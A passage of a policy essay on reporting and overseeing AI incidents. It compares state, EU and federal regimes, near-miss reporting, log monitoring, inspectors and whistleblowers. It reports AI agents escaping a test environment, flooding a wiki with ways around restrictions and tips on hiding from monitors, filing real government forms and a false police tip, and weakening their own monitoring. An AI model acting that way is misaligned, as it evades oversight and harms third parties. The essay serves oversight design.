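| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Large developers of similar models | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | The system's provider, and any organisation that uses it (the deployer) |
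| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | Much the same as California's | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach | The same kinds of serious harm and disruption, without the separate cybersecurity trigger |
| Clock starts | Developer discovers the incident | Developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Provider, or in some cases deployer, becomes aware of the incident |
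| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; less if the danger is imminent | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Provider: 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others. Deployer: immediately |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; police or another safety agency if the danger is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National market surveillance authority; deployers tell the provider first |
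| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None under the code; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | National fines, which for deployers can reach 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Public? | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Not automatically | Not automatically | Not automatically |

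SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. In the first, somebody steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and this causes death or injury. In the second, the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth, which requires no harm, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

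New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's law, but it has a shorter reporting deadline and a higher fine for repeat violations.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU code, which is voluntary, gives the details of this duty. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but it must still report these incidents.

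High-risk systems are those the AI Act lists for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the duties that apply to them, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The provider's duty to report incidents is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed, so in practice the reporting duty is probably delayed too. The dates for general-purpose models did not change, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026.

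All of these deadlines depend on when a company learns of an incident, which leaves room for argument about who in the company has to know. Somebody on OpenAI's network visited the German wiki on 21 June. If the incident had qualified under every regime and that visit counted as discovery, the reports would have been due on 24 June in New York, 26 June in Europe (as a cybersecurity breach) and 6 July in California. If discovery means when senior officials understood what had happened, all three dates would be later, perhaps by more than a month. An overseer could remove this ambiguity by counting from when any employee or contractor has the relevant facts.

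### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which the Trump administration now applies to AI in general.

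The document defines an SI control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys instructions that a criminal has hidden on a web page (a technique called prompt injection), the result is therefore not a control incident.

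The agencies distinguish a control incident, which an AI system causes, from a cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system. A control incident need not involve breaking into a computer. It can also occur when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine when it shouldn't.

A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. In the ordinary sense, a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. An agent that escapes its test environment and harms nobody has therefore caused a near miss in the ordinary sense, but a full control incident under the agencies' definition. If a network filter blocks the agent's escape, that is probably a control near miss. The agencies' definition suits an overseer worried about control, because whether an escaped agent hurts anyone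 is often a matter of luck.

Three of the ten practices concern disclosure. According to the summary in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a company should notify anyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, even if those systems weren't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. It should also make every legally required report, then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to the NSA and to NIST's AI centre, CAISSI. These voluntary reports should cover the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as any damage. The last practice is to tell the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a standard that a company could reasonably claim to have met after a week or after three months.

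Under an earlier practice, companies should set up channels for affected outsiders to report to *them*. The wiki's moderator might have used such a channel to alert OpenAI in early June, if he had suspected the company.

CAISSI may not be able to do much with the reports it receives. It has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to the White House. A laboratory might therefore hesitate to send the centre a frank account, because political appointees could read it.

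### What the White House task force has required and built

The practices became public during a dispute over visa forms. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself told the government about them.

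President Trump had just created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It responded by telling developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports its leaders' warning that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

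It's unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the demand. A month earlier, Merken and Scarcella had found no general law imposing such a duty, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. But the government can put pressure on a company in other ways, for example through the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that mislead customers about safety. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders.

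At that meeting the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar events. Two days later Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. By 12 November Michael had described progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, but the task force had not published any. It has until mid-February 2027, 120 days after the October meeting, to settle its recommendations.

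Companies that signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September also promised to appoint internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026. A committee overseeing those teams should meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The auditors might find incidents that a laboratory has not reported, but the accord has no legal force.

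The Justice Department issued guidance on 3 December saying it expects companies to detect problems with their AI quickly and fix them. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, the department also said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI. So in early December 2026 the federal government had a definition of a control incident, a list of voluntary practices and a strongly worded demand, but had imposed no general duty to report.

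### Applying the rules to a flooded wiki and a broken leg

OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with thousands of posts without being instructed to, and used it to share ways around OpenAI's restrictions. This fits the federal definition of a control incident well, though a single stray post might not count as "significant". The definition is unclear about agents that learned to evade the restrictions from other agents' posts. If those posts count as an adversarial source, the agents that followed them were "instructed" and fall outside the definition. The agencies probably didn't intend this, since it would exclude most of the agents in any group that coordinates.

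Nobody was hurt, so only SB 53's trigger for deception could apply. The agents shared advice on hiding their activity from human monitors, but OpenAI could argue that swapping answers to research questions does not show a materially greater risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The company makes that judgement first, and if it decides that the incident doesn't qualify, California may never learn that the question arose. The EU code has a similar gap, because posting on a wiki that anyone can edit is hardly a serious cybersecurity breach. Even so, the Commission received an incident report about the wiki, so somebody either read the rules broadly or reported without having to.

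For the second event, suppose an AI agent steers one of the invented hospital delivery robots. The agent has instructions to stop at closed fire doors, but it forces one open to save time and breaks a nurse's leg. This is a control incident, because the agent breached a limit on its task. If it had instead broken the nurse's leg by misjudging the distance in an open corridor, that would not be a control incident, and probably not a control near miss either.

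Under SB 53, reporting also depends on whether loss of control of a frontier model caused the injury, but the law doesn't define loss of control. Forcing the door plausibly qualifies, while misjudging the distance probably doesn't. The EU rules are based on harm instead, so either version would count if the AI system led to a serious enough injury.

| Rule | Agent floods a wiki | Agent forces a door and breaks a leg |
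|---|---|---|
| Federal practices (voluntary) | Control incident | Control incident |
| SB 53 | Probably no report | Probably a report within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably no report | Probably a report within 72 hours |
| EU code | Probably no report | Report within 15 days, if the harm is serious |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No report | Report within 15 days, if the robot counts as high-risk and the duties have begun |

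Most of these duties also fall on the wrong party for the second event. The nurse's colleagues and the robot company will know about the broken leg at once, but the developer of the underlying model may never hear of it, in which case it can't report it. Of the four regimes, only the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems place a duty on the organisation using the machine. The hospital would have to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. For AI built into products, that duty doesn't start until August 2028.

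### Whether to require reports of near misses

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, wants reporting regimes to cover near misses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, prefers voluntary channels for less serious events.

The distinction behind the industry's preference appears in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a government workshop in May that include a part on the Forum's own channel. The slides describe information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a government body about an event that meets a set threshold. On this view, near misses belong to the exchange, where engineers can describe a problem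 they only partly understand without first deciding whether it meets the threshold.

Experience in other industries supports GovAI's position. Near misses are common and can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, as the Therac-20's blown fuses might have done. If only deaths and injuries must be reported, a regulator will learn very little while agents are still mostly damaging wikis and web forms without hurting anyone. If sharing is voluntary, a laboratory can also share minor oddities and withhold a near miss that would alarm its customers.

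One objection to a reporting duty is volume. A cautious lawyer may see a near miss whenever a filter blocks an agent, and an office of a few people would have to read all the reports. A duty to report known faults can also discourage companies from looking for them. This objection is more serious for AI because a near miss inside a laboratory usually leaves no victim and no trace outside the company's own logs. Companies would therefore also need to be required to monitor their systems.

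The volume problem looks more manageable if a regulator asks for counts as well as written accounts. Suppose a laboratory runs a million agent tasks a month and its filters block 1,000 attempts to reach forbidden sites. The laboratory could report both totals and describe in full only the 20 attempts that got past at least one layer of protection. The regulator would know the rate, one blocked attempt per 1,000 tasks, and would have 20 accounts to read instead of 1,000. The laboratory could still design its filters to count fewer attempts, so someone independent would have to check the filters.

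So far US law has mostly been consistent with the Forum's position. The October practices request reports of near misses but don't require them. SB 53's rule on deceptive models is a small exception, because it can require a report even when nobody has been hurt.

### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

A candid incident report tells a regulator what happened, when the company found out and what it had failed to do, and the same information helps someone suing the company. The National Law Review expects the new federal definitions to shape "contracts, insurance questionnaires, and litigation discovery", the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. A company that calls an event a control incident has accepted, in the government's terms, that its agent compromised its controls.

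The October practices also ask companies to preserve far more evidence, including model weights, reasoning traces and actions that the system rejected. They don't mention legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. The National Law Review therefore advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is sensible for a defendant, but engineers who know that lawyers control the report may write less down and could omit information that another laboratory needs.

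In November the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a newsletter from a Washington think tank. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes this as a change from October's threats, meant to get AI companies to report.

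Accounts differ on who would benefit. Newsroom America describes companies hit by AI-driven attacks, CNA mentions providers of critical infrastructure, and Shorouk News mentions AI companies. The difference matters a great deal, because a laboratory whose AI agent broke into a bank would want forgiveness for the attack, while the bank would want forgiveness for its weak security. Forgiving the bank would do fairly little harm to other people.

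Even if federal agencies were flexible, the bank could still sue and a state could still investigate. A laboratory worried mainly about private lawsuits would have almost as much reason to stay silent as before.

Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* notes that a federal programme can protect voluntary reports to CISA from disclosure. The law behind that programme also bars the direct use of such a report in a civil lawsuit if the company submitted it in good faith. The law was written for threats to critical infrastructure, so it might not cover reports of a false tip to the police or a flooded wiki. A separate 2015 law protects companies that exchange information about digital threats, but CNA reported in November that the law would expire the following month.

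The objection to this is that victims need the same facts. Lawsuits produced much of the public evidence about the Therac-25 and Horizon. Victims of AI agents may be in an even weaker position, because they often don't know that an AI company was involved. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices focus too much on the laboratories. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and says that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. He also objects that the practices exclude prompt injection attacks, which companies using agents have to deal with. His company sells security services to potential victims, but that commercial interest doesn't weaken his complaint about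 delay.

American medicine has a compromise that would partly answer the objection. Under a 2005 law, hospitals can send analyses of their errors to specialist safety organisations, and courts generally cannot use those analyses as evidence. The law does not protect the patient's medical record, so the patient can still find out what happened. A similar law for AI could protect a laboratory's written analysis of why its agent misbehaved but leave the logs and transcripts open to anyone the agent had harmed.

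This only helps people who know they have been harmed, so the protection should depend on notifying everyone affected. To keep it, a laboratory might have to notify every affected party it could identify, within, say, five days of discovering the incident. It would lose the protection if one of them heard first from a journalist. Some laboratories would decide that the protection wasn't worth the lawsuits these notices would bring. But regulators would at least not reward a company for reporting an incident to them confidentially while keeping the injured party uninformed.

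## Finding faults that the responsible people did not report

A duty to report only reveals faults that someone in the company has noticed and is willing to report. An overseer can find some of the others through automatic records, outside inspectors, and whistleblowers who bypass the normal chain of command. These sources can work without the agreement of the person responsible for the fault, but each depends on someone else's cooperation.

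### Flight data monitoring

A pilot who descends too steeply towards a runway may not notice or may decide not to mention it, but an airline that monitors flight data can still find out. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes how US monitoring programmes of the same name work.

A recorder on the aircraft stores measurements from its sensors, sometimes more than 2,000 kinds, usually once a second. Software on the ground compares them with limits the airline has chosen, such as a maximum descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute on the approach. When a flight crosses a limit, the software marks an event, and staff check whether it is real. A damaged sensor or a legitimate manoeuvre can produce a false event. For example, moving across to a parallel runway looks in the data like straying off course.

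The software hides anything that identifies the crew. One person, the gatekeeper, can still look up their names for a limited time. The gatekeeper is typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' association. Nobody may contact a pilot about an event unless the gatekeeper agrees, and contact usually happens only when the data don't explain the event.

Airlines learn more from the combined data of many flights than from any single flight. If every type of aircraft descends steeply at one airport, the cause is more likely to be the airport's approach than the pilots.

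Airlines and pilots' associations told the FAA that they would stop taking part in flight-data programmes unless a regulation protected them. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) contains that regulation. Except for criminal or deliberate acts, the FAA will not use data from an approved programme in enforcement against the airline or its staff. The FAA had proposed to ban only punitive uses of the data and keep the right to use it in "remedial" enforcement, but most commenters objected strongly and it gave way. Under *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), the FAA also keeps the data it receives confidential.

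In return, the airline sends the FAA summary statistics and tells it about every corrective action. If the airline ignores a danger in its own data, the FAA can withdraw its approval, but data collected before then stays protected. The FAA can also send inspectors wherever the statistics suggest a problem, and it may take enforcement action over anything they see themselves. This arrangement seems sensible because the protected data shows the agency where to look, and the inspectors can collect evidence that it is free to use.

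In a 2026 statement, the FAA still describes the programme as voluntary. An individual pilot can't keep a steep descent out of the data, but an airline can decline to run a programme, and pilots as a group can refuse to support one. Monitoring that doesn't rely on staff reports may therefore still need staff consent.

Flight data also doesn't record what people were thinking. Six weeks before TWA Flight 514 crashed, a United crew misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. Monitoring could have shown that the plane was too low, if United had given its software the minimum altitude for that part of the approach, but not that the wording of the clearance had misled the crew, which was what other pilots needed to know. In the summary statistics, the flight would have been one low approach among thousands of normal ones.

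### Why better-connected cars seem to crash more

NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on conventional reports, and this can make a careful manufacturer look dangerous. Driverless taxis tend to record and transmit more data than many privately owned cars with Level 2 systems, which still need an attentive driver. The manufacturer of such a privately owned car may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on.

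Suppose two manufacturers' cars each drive the same distance. The first company's cars have 50 reportable crashes, and the company learns of 90% of them through remote data. The second company's cars have 80, and the company learns of 25% of them from customers. The regulator receives 45 reports from the first company and 20 from the second, so the safer cars appear more than twice as dangerous. In practice the regulator, NHTSA, can't adjust for distance, because it does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel.

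A remote connection reveals crashes only if it is designed to detect them. Ford collected data remotely to evaluate its BlueCruise driving system, but Consumer Reports notes that the programmes were not designed to transmit information about crashes. As a result, Ford took weeks to learn of two fatal crashes. The NTSB (2026) identified the lack of federal requirements for recording data as a safety problem, arguing that without such data, regulators and investigators cannot get critical information about crashes.

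Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) alleges that many companies have "drastically underreported" crashes, but it doesn't estimate how many are missing. The reporting order also gives companies a reason not to improve their crash detection, since a company that detects more crashes has to report more and may get worse headlines than a competitor that detects fewer. A rule requiring every car to record and transmit crash data would remove the advantage of detecting fewer crashes.

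### Whether logs can replace human reports

The case for relying on logs is fairly strong. A log entry doesn't depend on anyone's courage, spare time or opinion about what is worth reporting. The Dutch chemical plant's operators would have reported only 3 of the 33 errors they had corrected, and a good log might have recorded many of the rest. Logs also record normal operation, so an overseer can calculate how often faults occur. After the July breach, Hugging Face used its logs to reconstruct the agents' actions, which no employee could have done from memory. A company could reasonably stop asking staff to report events that a sensor measures reliably.

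However, somebody has to decide which entries should raise an alarm. When Anthropic's model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, its instructions did not prohibit submitting forms, so an alarm triggered only by breaking an explicit rule would not have gone off.

Staff also have to read the alerts. Suppose a laboratory's agents perform a million tasks a month, and 100 of these contain a serious fault. An alarm that catches 90% of the faulty tasks and goes off by mistake on 1% of the others will produce 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If the staff have time to read 500 alerts chosen at random, they will find only 4 or 5 of the 100 faults. A less sensitive alarm might catch 60% of the faults and go off by mistake on 0.04% of the other tasks. The staff could then read all of the roughly 460 alerts and find 60 faults. A laboratory that advertises the share of faults its alarm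 catches should also say how many alerts its staff read.

The people who read a log may not tell anyone else what it shows. Fujitsu kept a log of Horizon's known errors while courts convicted sub-postmasters who had never seen the log.

A faulty system can also corrupt its own record. The Therac-25 recorded an underdose while it was burning a patient. An AI agent that writes software may also be able to alter the software that monitors it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of a system meant to detect misbehaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

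The laboratory needs to store monitoring records where the agent can't change them. It also needs a separate count of tasks to detect records that were never made. For example, if the computers that start agents show 10,000 tasks and the monitoring system has records of 9,940, then 60 tasks ran unmonitored and the laboratory should find out why. Planting test faults can show whether the alarm still works on the monitored tasks.

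### What an outside inspector needs to see

An inspector who sees only the incidents a company has selected can check the company's account of them but can't discover the ones it left out. To find an undisclosed fault, the inspector has to choose what to examine from a complete set of records.

Random sampling works well for common faults. If one task in 1,000 contains misbehaviour and the inspector can recognise it, reading 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If the rate is one in a million, the inspector would have to read three million transcripts for the same chance. An inspector looking for rare faults therefore needs to be able to search all the records, probably with the help of an AI model, for signs such as an agent using somebody else's password.

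The inspector also needs a way to check whether the records are complete, which could mean comparing them with a count of tasks from the computers that started them. Private interviews with engineers would help too, since staff often know about oddities that nobody has written up. The inspector must also be free to tell a regulator about a serious fault without the company's permission, because an inspector who needs permission may keep quiet about the fault too.

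An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company for months, could learn of an unreported fault sooner than an auditor who visits once a year. At Cruise, an engineering director described the dragging of a pedestrian in a chat channel, and an evaluator in that channel could have known about it before the company first met with a regulator. Lawyers found the same information in Cruise's messages, but only after the company had lost its permit.

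Laboratories have given outsiders much narrower access than this. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI set the scope of their review. OpenAI also says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the breach. Both reviews concerned an incident that was already public. Checking a company's account of a known breach is useful, but it differs from searching for unreported ones.

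The auditors that companies promised in the White House accord can find only what those companies let them examine. An auditor who checks only that a company has an incident process and that staff follow it could approve a company that has overlooked dozens of faults. Hospital inspections had a similar weakness, because inspectors did not routinely check how a hospital detected harm.

An evaluator who works inside a company for a long time depends on it for a desk, and perhaps for a fee, and so has even more reason than a visiting reviewer to stay on good terms with it. Managers may also move awkward conversations to channels the evaluator can't see. A regulator could reduce the dependence by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on all the laboratories, but managers could still hide conversations from them.

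### Thirty whistleblowers

When records are incomplete and inspectors see only what the company shows them, an overseer may still hear about a fault from an employee. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined who blows the whistle and what happens to them. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of whistleblowers, Wikipedia's and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic articles. They give many results as ranges because some facts were unavailable.

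| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, often among others | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harmed their career | 43–57% |
| Helped their career | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually told someone outside it. Most gave their first tip within a year of discovering the problem. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on a report, and a similar share had feared retaliation. Of the four who sought anonymity, two were later exposed.

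All 30 whistleblowers spoke up and got attention, so the sample is a poor guide to people who stayed silent. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting what colleagues who kept quiet had faced, but they found little information. The cases are also famous, and anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, so the 13% figure for anonymity is probably too low. The retaliation figure may be too high, because a dismissal makes a better news story and gives an advocacy group someone to defend. Motives are even harder to establish, because whistleblowers want to appear principled. A separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, all of whom could have received money for their reports, also found that integrity, justice and altruism were the leading motives.

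### What rewards add

Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample contains little evidence about rewards. A larger study by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), provides more. It examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than either the auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator.

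In health care, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. Health companies often sell to the government, and under the federal False Claims Act, whistleblowers receive a share of the money the government recovers from fraud against it. Rewards probably explain much of the gap, although health care may differ in other ways, such as how many employees can see a false bill. The study also does not count frauds that nobody discovered.

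The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. Beri and Baker recommend a similar or higher share for AI, partly because whistleblowers may give up unusually well-paid careers. But California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 per violation under the SEC's formula. By contrast, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A reward scheme for AI would need much larger fines or a fund of its own, and even then rewards would not help uncover a fault that broke no law and led to no fine.

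### Who may report what to whom

The protections for AI whistleblowers differ a good deal in scope.

| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to investigate |
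| EU whistleblower channel | People with a work connection to an AI developer | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | The EU AI Office, anonymously if they wish |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities or the company |
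| OpenAI's policy | Employees | Concerns about AI safety, the law or company policy | Managers, several internal departments, an anonymous line, or government agencies |

The EU channel opened in November 2025, and the EU's general law against retaliation has covered reports about the AI Act since August 2026. The American bill dates from May 2025 and offers no rewards. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley tried to hurry the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. Grassley and another senator had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

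The legal tests matter most when a danger is serious but no law forbids it. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who realised beforehand that a model might escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face. SB 53 would protect a warning about that danger only if the danger arose from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a very high threshold. The federal bill would clearly be better for the employee, because it would require only a "substantial and specific" danger, a standard that has protected US government employees for decades. A warning about the German wiki might fail both tests, because flooding a wiki puts hardly anyone in danger.

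SB 53's limit on who is covered may be just as important. An engineer who maintains a company's servers could be the first to notice an agent's strange traffic, but might not be covered if the job doesn't include assessing the risk of critical incidents. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

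The policy OpenAI (2026) published in January covers the widest range of subjects, and would cover a concern about the wiki. It prohibits retaliation and names several government agencies that employees may contact. But OpenAI itself investigates complaints made under the policy, and some of them will be about its own managers.

Even a good law can be hard to use, because an employer seldom admits that it dismissed someone for speaking up. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had recently objected to the launch of a product. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can employees who are deciding whether to raise a concern.

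### False reports, trade secrets and trust

Rewards and protections will attract some false reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. If false accusations regularly led to fines, a company would expect to be fined whether or not it obeyed the law, so it would have less reason to obey. Agencies therefore need enough staff to check tips carefully before acting on them. Claims about machines are often easier to check than claims about people. If an engineer says that an agent entered a bank's network on a certain date, investigators should be able to check this in the logs. A claim that managers knew about the danger and ignored it takes far longer to investigate.

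Companies have a better case on trade secrets. A whistleblower who published details of how a laboratory trains its models could help its competitors or a hostile government. OpenAI forbids current and former staff to reveal such secrets except in legally protected disclosures. But an overseer rarely needs the secrets to start an inquiry. An employee can describe what the agent did and where the records are, and the agency can then demand the documents and keep them confidential. Since 2016, US law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. That exception doesn't explicitly cover dangers that break no law, so Congress would need to extend it to match the pending bill.

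The objection about trust is that employees who can go to a regulator will stop raising problems with their colleagues, and that managers will tell them less. The 30 cases offer some reassurance, since half of the whistleblowers first raised the problem inside the organisation, though most eventually left it. Regulators can encourage employees to report internally first. The SEC, for example, lets them do so and keep their place in the queue for a reward if they go to the SEC within 120 days.

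The effect on managers is harder to prevent. A company worried about leaks might have kept news of Cruise's dragging incident out of a chat channel that dozens of people could read. Fewer employees could then have told a regulator, but fewer could also have noticed that the company's report omitted the dragging.

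## Using fiction, scenarios and exercises to test an oversight arrangement

An overseer can look for weaknesses in a reporting arrangement by working through a story in which somebody hides a fault. The overseer turns the story into a model by listing who knows of the fault, what each person would gain or lose by telling, and where the information stops. The overseer then looks for a single change that would have altered the outcome. The gains and losses are the terms of the reporter's formula, though stories rarely include figures for them.

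### A secret kept from the investigator

"Little Lost Robot", a story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), takes place at a research base in space. Asimov's robots obey a First Law, which forbids them to harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction. Ordinary robots kept dragging the base's physicists out of weak radiation that was safe for short periods, so the government secretly had some robots built without the second half of the law. One of these, Nestor 10, disappears. The staff work out that it is hiding on a cargo ship among 62 ordinary robots that look exactly like it. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's chief psychologist, has to find it.

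| Who | What they know | What telling would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald Black, a physicist | What he last said to the robot | Blame |
| General Kallner, head of the project | The changed law | A public outcry against robots |
| Peter Bogert, the manufacturer's mathematician | The changed law, and that it makes the robots less stable | Harm to the company, and perhaps to his promotion |
| Susan Calvin | How robots think, but nothing about the changed law until she arrives | Prison, if she tells the public |

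Black knows the fact that explains the robot's behaviour, but he discloses it in stages. He first says that he told the robot to go away. When Calvin asks for his exact words, he admits that he said "Go lose yourself", and finally he repeats the insults that went with it. She gets him to talk by saying that nobody is to blame, and she later announces, before the general can object, that he won't be disciplined. The exact words matter because a robot must obey orders, and Nestor 10 is hiding and lying about its identity because Black angrily told it to lose itself.

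People at the base had also missed an earlier warning. Black and his colleagues found the modified robots irritating, because they were calm and slow and spoke up when they thought a person was wrong. Nobody complained to Kallner, because the staff didn't want to lose the robots and weren't sure how he would take minor complaints. But a complaint might not have helped much, because recognizing the robots' attitude as a symptom required knowing about both the changed law and robot psychology. Kallner knew about the law but little about robot psychology, and Calvin, who understood robot psychology, didn't know the law had been changed.

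The best single change depends on the outcome the overseer cares about. Serial numbers would have identified the missing robot in minutes. The manufacturer left them off the whole model to keep the modification quiet, but it could have numbered every robot and given Kallner a private list of the modified ones. Serial numbers would not have made the robots less dangerous, though. For that, somebody would have had to consult Calvin before building them and let her refuse. Bogert tells her that her resignation would have changed nothing, and he is probably right.

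Calvin's second test fails because the robots have talked to each other. She expects the ordinary robots to risk their lives to save a man from a falling weight, and Nestor 10 to stay in its seat. All 63 stay seated, because one of them had suggested the night before that a robot destroyed on the way would save nobody, and the rest had agreed. They give Calvin nearly the same explanation and can't remember whose idea it was. For the final test, which succeeds, she keeps the robots from talking to each other after their briefing. A regulator who interviews engineers after a company meeting about an incident may likewise hear one shared explanation without learning where it came from.

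### When a report destroys the machine

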